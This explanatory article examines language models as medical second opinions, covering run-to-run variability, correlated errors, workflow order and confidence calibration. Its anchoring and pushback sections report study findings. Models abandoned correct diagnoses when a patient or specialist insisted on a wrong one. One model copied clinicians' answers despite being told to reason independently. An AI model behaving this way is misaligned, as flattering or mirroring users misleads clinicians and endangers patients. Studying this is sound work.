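# Language Models as a Second Opinion in Medicine: Confidence Bounds, Perturbation Tests and Over-reliance

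## What a second opinion from a language model is

A second opinion in medicine is meant to confirm or challenge the first clinician's judgment. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, define it as a re-evaluation of the diagnosis or treatment by a second, independent doctor from the same field. Clinicians can now also put a case to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate written replies. The reply often resembles a colleague's consultation note, but whether it counts as a second opinion depends on things a clinician cannot tell from the reply alone, such as how often similar replies are wrong.

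### Why doctors ask for another opinion

Diagnostic error is common in hospitals. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine wards at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. It found at least one missed opportunity to reach a correct and timely diagnosis in 52 patients (15%), 43 of whom came to some harm. In 40 of the 52, doctors did not consider the right diagnosis or considered it late. This was the most frequent failing, and a second reader might repair it. In one case, a patient whose blood thinner the team had paused developed sharp chest pain on breathing in. The team suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on the chest X-ray and waited. A scan showed blood clots in both lungs, but only after the patient had fainted. The 15% figure rests on judgments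 made in hindsight, and the two reviewers initially disagreed about 48 of the 347 patients.

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) measured how often a second opinion changed the diagnosis for 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to one academic medical center. The final diagnosis was distinctly different from the referral diagnosis in 21% of cases, a refinement of it in 66% and the same in 12%. Many such patients have puzzling problems, which raises the rate. When patients sought the second opinion themselves, the diagnosis changed in 13% to 15% of cases, according to studies reviewed in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021).

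A second opinion can change a diagnosis without improving it. *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) found that second opinions changed the diagnosis or treatment of more than 40% of participants, but it remained unclear how often the second opinion was correct. Likewise, a language model's frequent disagreement with doctors is evidence of its value only if the model tends to be right where they are wrong.

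### What the model receives and returns

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain after a long flight. One calf is swollen, her lungs are clear and she has no fever. Her clinician suspects muscle pain. A language model, given the same findings, ranks pulmonary embolism first. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot, usually from a leg vein, that has lodged in the arteries of the lungs.

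The input is text, either typed by the clinician or drawn from the patient's record, and the output depends on the request. In the talk *Towards an AI Second Opinion*, Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School, shows a typical prompt. It tells the model to act as an emergency physician and supplies the case in stages, starting with the triage note, followed by the examination, imaging and blood tests. After each stage, the model must give its full differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. For each condition, it must list the findings for and against, give a likelihood as a percentage, and then name the tests it would order next.

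One reply in the talk concerns a man with long-lasting fevers and weight loss. It gives lymphoma 30%, disseminated tuberculosis 20% and endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, 15%, followed by seven less likely conditions. The model generated these percentages, which add up to 100, in the same way as the words around them. They are not measured frequencies, and one could learn how far to trust them only by comparing them with the eventual diagnoses of many patients. A clinician can also ask for a single risk estimate, such as the probability that the woman with the swollen calf has a pulmonary embolism.

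Advice on next steps is harder to judge than a diagnosis, because it may have no single right answer. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gives the example of a two-centimeter nodule found by chance in the upper part of a lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a limited life expectancy. A model can weigh such circumstances only if someone has written them down. Diagnosis also depends on what is recorded. If nobody records the flight or examines the calf, the model works from a less alarming case.

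Computers gave advice on diagnosis long before language models existed. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, trace expert systems for diagnosis to 1970s programs such as MYCIN, which applied hand-written rules. According to Rodman, later programs that generated lists of diagnoses, such as DXplain and Isabel, looked promising in experiments but had little effect in practice. Rule-based alerts in record systems work on a similar principle to MYCIN. Someone writes a condition, such as a prescription for a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and the software issues a warning whenever it is met.

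Such a rule covers only the cases its author foresaw, and it usually needs the relevant fact in a fixed field of the record. But people can inspect it, and it gives the same output for the same input. A language model can combine the flight, the calf and the character of the pain when they are described in ordinary prose, though nobody wrote a rule for that combination. However, people can't look up the rule it applied, and it may give a different answer if run again on the same notes.

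### Why the same case can get different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, set out the mechanism. At each step the model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score *z*(*v*), and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

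p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens *u*. The temperature *T* is a setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text used for the next step.

Suppose that at the point where the model names its leading diagnosis for the woman after the flight, only two continuations are in play. "Pulmonary" has a score of 2 and "muscle" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73%; at 0.5 it has 88%. At the higher setting, then, more than one run in four would put a muscle problem first, and the explanation that followed would build on that start. (The scores are invented too.)

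As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token, which should end the variation but often does not. In October 2026, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments (seven models, each through two routes), repeating each request word for word five times a day on two days. The task was to judge whether a medical device's documents met a stated requirement, so the results are about the software's consistency, not about patients. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. Eight did not allow a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and still changed its verdict within a day on 4 of the 70 requests through one route, though on none through the other.

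Part of the explanation is rounding. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can alter the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Suzuki tested this on an open model, Gemma 4 31B, running on a dedicated machine. With software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all outputs were identical. Without it, and with eight senders submitting requests at once, the verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests. Hospitals that rent a model through a commercial service generally cannot see or control this part of the system.

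A model can also repeat its verdict but cite different evidence for it. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through its developer's own service, changed its verdict within a day on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages as evidence on 23. For a clinician who wants to check an opinion against the notes, changes in the cited evidence matter at least as much as changes in the verdict.

Models' answers also vary when they are given the same clinical case more than once. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four models 107 real cases of cancer of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts from a Korean hospital. Each model chose among five options, such as surgery or chemotherapy, four times per case in separate sessions. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro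 and 30.2% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found more agreement with newer models and easier questions. They put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three models twice in July 2026, about ten days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Unannounced changes to the services between the two rounds may account for some of the inconsistency.

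Diagnosis varies in a similar way. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), two runs of a clinical system called Doctorina on 150 primary care cases agreed in 128 of them on whether its top diagnosis matched the reference. In the other 22 cases, only one of the two runs ranked the right condition first.

Newer models do not seem to be reliably more consistent from run to run, and consistency does not seem to be a reliable sign of being right. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases ten times each to 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, and found no clear trend in variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a mix of right and wrong advice on only 5 cases, but it was wrong all ten times on 22. The later o4-mini-high gave mixed advice on 20 cases and was always wrong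 on just 4. Shyr and colleagues, working with older models and 100 runs per case and prompt, also found no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy. Disagreement between runs is still worth knowing about, because a clinician who asks once sees only one of several possible answers, with no indication of what the others would have been.

### Three roles

The most familiar way for a language model to enter a clinician's work is at the clinician's request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version of AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, which runs 16 outpatient facilities in and around Nairobi. The clinician presses a button in the record system and selects one of four prompts, and the software sends material from the patient's record to GPT-4. With the fullest prompt, the model returns a differential diagnosis, suggested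 tests, gaps in the history and examination, and treatments based on guidelines. Clinicians may request less in practice. The twelve whom Rahdari and colleagues observed mostly used language models to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. For example, a clinician who asks only whether muscle pain can follow a long flight may get a correct answer without getting a second opinion.

The second role is a background check that runs without being requested. OpenAI describes a later version of AI Consult that runs during every visit and receives the clinician's notes, without patient identifiers, at key points. It returns a green mark if it finds no concern, a yellow one for a moderate concern that the clinician may choose to read, and a red one for a safety-critical problem that the clinician must view before continuing. A background check can catch an error that the clinician has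 no reason to suspect. Researchers have tested decision support in Kenyan primary care in a cluster-randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. But a green mark is also an opinion, and if the check missed the woman's embolism, the clinician would see the same reassuring mark as for a patient with a strained muscle.

In the third role the model decides alone, so variation between runs directly affects care. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks in a simulated record system, running each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others. Both models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, so these rates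 are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Xiao and colleagues still advise against letting even the newer models they tested determine emergency triage independently. A second opinion requires a first, so only the other two roles, the requested opinion and the background check, count as second opinions.

### Four requirements

A human consultant who changes an assessment can explain why, and the first doctor can question the explanation. A model can also generate an explanation when asked, but Shyr and colleagues point out that it provides no rigorous account of its own variability. Its opinion therefore needs an external check, especially because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

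Four requirements follow, and the woman with the swollen calf illustrates each.

- Independence: the model assesses her findings without seeing that the clinician suspects muscle pain, and the clinician commits to a view before seeing the model's.
- A confidence bound: the opinion comes with a stated limit on error, such as a set of diagnoses that contains the right one in at least 90% of comparable cases.
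- Perturbation tests: deliberate changes to the case show whether the ranking holds when the same findings appear in a different order, and whether it shifts when the swollen calf and the flight disappear.
- A record: the hospital keeps what the model received, which version ran and what it returned, so that another person can later establish how pulmonary embolism came to head the list.

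## Keeping the two opinions independent

How often a model is right when the clinician is wrong depends on the clinician's error rate *p*, the model's error rate *q* and the correlation *r* between their errors. If *r* is 0, the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong, but if *r* is positive, the two tend to be wrong about the same patients.

### What shared errors cost

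Score each opinion 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between the two scores is the amount by which the chance of a joint error exceeds *pq*, divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging gives the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Suppose the clinician misjudges 200 of 1,000 patients and the model misjudges 150. If their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), both misjudge 30 patients, so the model is right in 170 of the 200 cases the clinician gets wrong, or 85%. If *r* is 0.4, both misjudge 87 patients, and the model is right in only about 56% of those 200 cases. The model's overall accuracy is 85% either way, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the clinician's errors it would catch. At the highest correlation these error rates allow, 0.84, the model is wrong only when the clinician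 is too, and it catches just a quarter of the clinician's errors.

Some correlation is unavoidable because some cases are hard for everyone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers to 2,133 written cases with those of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Neither side saw the other's answers. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models in 34% to 54%. Where physicians missed it, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time. With these percentages, the formula gives an *r* of about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the correlation may be different for newer ones.

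Zöller and colleagues also found that models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

In a small study with a newer model, the model again got many of the physicians' missed cases right but shared some of their errors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that 17 of 40 cases were misdiagnosed by most of the senior physicians when they worked unaided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 13 of those 17 right. It missed the other four, but none of the cases that most of the senior physicians got right. After the physicians received the model's help, the number of cases that only the model got right fell from 13 to 4, but the number that both the model and most of the physicians missed fell only from 4 to 3.

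A hospital can't make hard cases easy. It can, however, avoid the extra correlation that arises when one opinion shapes the other.

### From free access to a fixed order

The first trials let physicians consult the model before or after forming their own opinion. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, while another 25 used only the usual resources. The median score per case was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model did not clearly save time either, with a median of 519 seconds per case compared with 565 without it.

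The 2025 trial of treatment and testing decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a better result. Its 92 physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, and the model alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using the model spent about two minutes longer on each case, but the extra time explained only a small part of the gain. Physicians in both trials chose when to consult the model and what to tell it, so neither trial can separate the value of the advice from the effect of its timing.

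In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4 and randomly assigned 70 US physicians to a model-first or a model-second group. The cases were the same six vignettes used in the 2024 trial. The 27 physicians in the model-first group read the model's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the model-second group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. After reading its reply, they could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a synthesis, a table showing where the two opinions agreed or differed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Graders who did not know the source of an answer scored it on a 19-point scale.

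Scores averaged 85% with the model first, 82% with it second and 75% with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the first two was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The model alone averaged 87%. The abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the rounded median of 89.5% reported in the discussion.

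The 75% comes from the first answers of the model-second physicians, not from a third randomized group, so part of their rise to 82% may reflect a second look at the case. Their revisions raised scores on actionable decisions in 52 of the 146 cases and lowered them in 12 (8%), usually by one point out of four.

The model-first group's advantage on actionable decisions is hard to interpret. People tend to shift their judgment toward an opinion they have already seen, an effect known as anchoring, and Everett and colleagues suspect that this made the model's opinion more persuasive when physicians saw it first. The model outscored unaided physicians by 12 points on these vignettes, so anything that moved physicians toward its answers was likely to raise their scores. The same effect would lower their scores on cases the model gets wrong. Trials with deliberately wrong advice can test this directly.

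### The model anchors too

During the trial, Everett and colleagues noticed that the model's opinions were suspiciously similar to the physicians', although the prompt told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it had done so, they compared 29 of the model's analyses from each group, covering two vignettes, with physicians' initial answers. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's "independent" analysis in 48% of cases when the model had received those answers, and in 3% when the model went first. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

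The comparison is small, and the researchers made it only after seeing the transcripts. But the result has a plausible mechanism, because telling the model to disregard a passage does not remove it from the text on which the model bases each next word.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models and running each case 20 times. Each model assessed the case without expert input, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a flawed version from which the researchers had removed the right diagnosis. All the prompts asked for an independent analysis. The expert's list raised the share of replies that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, while the flawed list lowered it by 5.4 points.

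Showing the model what the clinician thinks produces an average gain almost four times the average loss, but the two shouldn't be weighted equally when the model is giving a second opinion. In the cases behind the gain, the expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model that repeats it tells the clinician nothing new. The loss occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion could help most. Repetition can even do harm, because a clinician may mistake it for independent confirmation.

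The loss from the flawed list depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, and GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without a reasoning step. With more reasoning, meaning more text generated before the answer, GPT-5 lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The flawed input also contained harmful next steps of the kind an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Exposure to this input raised GPT-4o's overlap with these steps by 34.2 percentage points. The increase was 4.5 to 6.5 points for the GPT-5 reasoning configurations and at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital using one of the more resistant models takes less risk by showing it the clinician's view, but it would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

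It can be reasonable to share the clinician's view with the model, because it may rest on something missing from the notes, such as how ill the patient looks. Usually, though, it is better to add the observation and leave out the conclusion. For the woman with chest pain after a long flight, "tender when the chest wall is pressed" is a finding the model can use, while "probably muscle pain" reveals the answer the clinician expects. If the clinician does share a view, it helps to say that it is uncertain. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the diagnoses they had lost to the flawed list, and they still benefited from the expert's list.

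The notes can still hint at a suspected diagnosis after it has been deleted. In *CLIMB* (2026), researchers tested GPT-5.6 on consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. The model was about twice as likely to identify the condition whose findings came first. A clinician who suspects muscle pain might begin a woman's note with the heavy suitcase she lifted and mention her calf in the last line. Even with the diagnosis deleted, that order could lead the model to favor muscle pain.

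### When the user pushes back

Anchoring can happen without any argument, but models may also give in when a user insists on a wrong answer (sycophancy). *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model first gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief over three further turns without adding any clinical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease half the time.

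The two newest commercial models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in 10.7% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to something the patient had never mentioned. Across the models, a patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease caused more changes than most patients who named one. So a clinician who replies "are you sure?" may get a new answer only because they expressed doubt. Both commercial models were free-tier versions, and stronger versions may be harder to sway.

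A senior clinician's firm opinion adds to the pressure on a model to agree, both because it carries authority and because it is worded definitely. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five models 200 scenarios in March 2026, with the optional reasoning modes switched off. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with a neutral prompt to 35.5% when the prompt stated that a specialist considered the findings consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. With the specialist's opinion in the prompt, the models' stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong opinions did more damage when worded definitely than when worded tentatively.

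A model that never yields would also be a problem, because sometimes the clinician is right. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched every time when it had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, and 97% of the time when it had chosen the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A switch by GPT-4o is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. The GPT-5 reasoning configurations switched in about 27% of the first kind of case and 6% to 7% of the second. Their switches are stronger evidence, but they also kept a wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician tried to correct it.

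Whether the clinician gave reasons had no consistent effect across models. GPT-5 without reasoning was more likely to abandon a right answer when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis (45.7%) than when the clinician simply asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to do so when the clinician simply asserted the diagnosis (73.9% against 42.9%). The second opinion to keep is the model's first answer, given before any discussion, though later replies may still help find overlooked evidence.

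### Three workflows compared

The workflows differ in what each side knows when it forms its opinion.

| Workflow | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | The model assesses the findings | The clinician reads its opinion | The clinician forms a judgment |
| Clinician first, model blinded | The clinician records a judgment | The model assesses the findings without seeing that judgment | The clinician compares the two and keeps or revises the first |
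| Synthesis | The clinician and the model each record an opinion | The model receives both and compares them | The clinician reads the comparison and decides |

Putting the model first keeps the clinician's view out of its analysis, and Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily. This order may also be slightly faster. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 631 seconds per case with the model first and 688 with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure. But with the model first, the clinician never forms an unaided judgment. If the model dismisses the woman's swollen calf, the clinician may examine it less carefully, and nobody can later tell what the clinician would have concluded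 alone.

In the second workflow, the clinician answers first and the model doesn't see that answer, so the two opinions are formed independently. Everett and colleagues did not test this workflow. Their model-second physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, so the model could anchor on those answers, while physicians in the other group could anchor on the model's answer. We therefore can't tell from this trial how well the second workflow would perform.

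That workflow fits how some doctors already work. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically developed their own ideas before checking them with a model. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. But forming a view first does not guarantee a careful comparison afterwards. The clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues observed tended to scan a reply for a single confirming detail and then move on. Blinding the model to the clinician's opinion at least makes such a detail more meaningful, because the model did not take it from the clinician.

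Blinding the model to the clinician's diagnosis also takes some engineering. A background check that reads the clinician's notes, as in the Kenyan clinics, will often receive the working diagnosis along with the findings. To prevent this, the software would have to send the history, examination and test results without the diagnosis, or run before the clinician writes an assessment.

A synthesis can save the clinician from lining up two long lists, but it brings the opinions together again. Lopez and colleagues warn that this can introduce anchoring, however carefully a hospital has separated the earlier steps. The system may also omit the synthesis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it left out the comparison it was supposed to provide in 10% of the cases where the model's opinion came second.

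One safeguard is to record both opinions before the synthesis begins and leave them unchanged. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of models acting as panels of specialists, each simulated specialist writes an opinion without seeing the others', and the later discussion cannot alter it. In the woman's case, a clinician could then check whether a synthesis that favors muscle pain has played down an embolism that the model originally ranked first.

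### Who settles a disagreement

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physician made the final decision. This is the simplest rule and keeps responsibility with the person treating the patient, but it also means that physicians judge between their own opinion and the second one. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, discuss a proposal that physicians should have to justify a decision that departs from the second opinion, whereas agreement would confirm their judgment. They question whether agreement and disagreement differ in this way.

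The joint-error formula shows that agreement between clinician and model is less reassuring when their errors are correlated. Consider error rates of 20% and 15% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism. If the errors are uncorrelated, about 4% of the answers on which the two agree are wrong. If the correlation is 0.4, about 11% are wrong.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes another rule, in which a clinician and a model judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second clinician breaks the tie if they don't, so every final answer has the support of at least one human. The paper concludes that this matches a majority vote among human experts as long as the model is as good as the average human decision maker. It suggests using the rule immediately in mammogram screening, which already relies on several independent readers.

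The amount of extra work depends on how often a tie-breaker is needed. With the same error rates and uncorrelated errors, clinician and model disagree about 290 of 1,000 patients. Suppose a second clinician, who is also wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other two, settles these disagreements. Errors then fall from the first clinician's 200 to 88. If the first clinician's and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.4, only 176 patients need a tie-breaker, but 122 errors remain. Less disagreement saves work, but it may mean that clinician and model make the same mistakes. These error figures are optimistic because the cases on which the first two opinions differ are probably harder than average for the second clinician.

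Unaided physicians in the 2024 trial typically spent 565 seconds on a vignette. At that rate, the tie-breaker would add roughly 2.7 minutes per patient, averaged over all 1,000 patients, if errors were uncorrelated, and 1.7 minutes if their correlation were 0.4. Having a second clinician read every case would add more than nine minutes per patient. Real patients take longer than vignettes, and the second clinician must be available when a disagreement arises.

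Open-ended diagnosis needs a narrower trigger, because two ranked lists almost always differ somewhere. A hospital could call in the second clinician only when the difference would change what happens to the patient next. That would include a disagreement over whether the patient has muscle pain or a pulmonary embolism, but not two names for the same harmless chest-wall pain. Even then, a test may settle the matter better than another opinion. If the woman's clinician and the model disagree about whether she has a clot, a blood test or a scan can supply evidence that neither had.

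## How a model's confidence is measured and checked

Suppose the model ranks pulmonary embolism first for the woman with chest pain after a long flight, with a figure of 70%. Her clinician can't use that figure without knowing what it is a percentage of.

### Three meanings of 70%

A figure such as 70% may be a confidence score, which is meant to express the chance that the top diagnosis is right. The score can't be checked on one patient, but over many patients, about 70% of the answers with that score should be right.

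A model's confidence figure may instead estimate a patient's risk of an event, such as the chance that a woman's pain comes from a clot. The most important risk can come from a less likely diagnosis. If the model is 70% confident that her pain is muscular and 15% confident that it is an embolism, its top diagnosis is probably right, but she still needs a test for a clot.

Confidence may also be measured as the share of repeated runs that agree. Suppose the hospital runs the same notes 20 times and 14 runs name pulmonary embolism. The 95% interval around that 70% runs from about 48% to 86%. It describes how often this model would name embolism if it kept running on these notes, not the chance that the woman has one. With 1,400 of 2,000 runs, the interval would shrink to about 68% to 72%, but the clinician would know no more about whether she has an embolism. If the model names embolism too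 readily whenever a note mentions a flight, extra runs will repeat the mistake.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether a language model's probabilities can be used to estimate a patient's risk. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, about sepsis, abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure. Doctors had determined the true diagnoses from the patients' charts. Neither the percentages the models stated nor the probabilities behind their yes-or-no answers ranked patients better than chance. The yes-or-no probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same measurements did better on all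 three conditions. Both language models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the warning in the paper's subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability" still applies.

### Four ways to obtain a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. The prompt can ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 with the answer, or a second prompt can show the model the question and its answer and ask how certain it is. This works with any commercial service, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

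A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer this way reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Another method uses the token probabilities from which the software draws each word. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes it for multiple-choice questions. When the model answers, the software takes the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D and converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probability of the chosen letter is the confidence score.

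Measuring confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words takes only one run, but commercial services often restrict access to those probabilities. The method also works less well for free text, where several wordings share the probability of one diagnosis. A model might give 40% to "pulmonary embolism," 25% to "PE" and 10% to "blood clot in the lung," and none of these figures is its probability for the condition. The probabilities can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning has settled on embolism, the model is almost certain to write that word next, however weak the reasoning was.

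Repeated sampling avoids the need for token probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Run the same notes several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "PE" and "clot in the lung" count as one diagnosis.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The simplest measure is the share of runs in the largest group. Entropy also takes account of how the remaining runs divide. If *p* is the share of runs in each group, then:

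H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

If a model diagnoses embolism in 14 of 20 runs and muscle strain in the other 6, the entropy *H* is 0.88 bits. If it instead diagnoses muscle strain in 4 runs and pneumonia in 2, *H* rises to 1.16 bits, even though embolism's share is still 70%. Researchers call this measure semantic entropy when the answers are grouped by meaning rather than wording.

Running a model twenty times costs about twenty times as much as running it once, and a person or a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method also fails when a model is consistently wrong, as GPT-3.5 Turbo often was in the test by Kopka and colleagues.

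A different model may catch an error that the first one keeps repeating. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first one's answer without generating any text. Its token probabilities measure how unexpected the answer is, and a very unexpected answer is likely to be wrong. On non-medical tasks, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined repeated sampling with disagreement between models. The combination separated right from wrong answers much better on some tasks, but helped less where a question had many acceptable answers.

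Since models often share errors, a second model's agreement is weak reassurance, but its disagreement is a good reason to check.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a hospital checks a model's confidence scores on 200 cases with known answers. The model gave 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, and 72 of those were right. It gave 60% confidence to the other 100, and 58 of those were right.

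Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = (100/200)·|0.72 − 0.90| + (100/200)·|0.58 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

On average, then, confidence is off by 10 percentage points, and nearly all of the error comes from the answers at 90%.

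The result depends on the bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out within a wide bin. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) note in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* that when a model gives almost every answer a confidence near 100%, the other bins hold too few answers for a reliable estimate. They therefore prefer bins with equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over the 200 answers is 0.239. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected penalty q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the score rewards honest confidence.

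But a model can get a good Brier score without giving good answers. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, someone who guesses on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875. That is better than the model's score in the example, although the guesser is wrong three times out of four.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. The example has 130 right and 70 wrong answers, which form 9,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,024 pairs and ties with the wrong one in 4,452, so the AUROC is 0.58.

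A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 65% confidence for all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 65% of them were right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and a clinician couldn't use the confidence to decide which answers to check first. Gao and colleagues found something similar for sepsis, where nearly constant token probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09.

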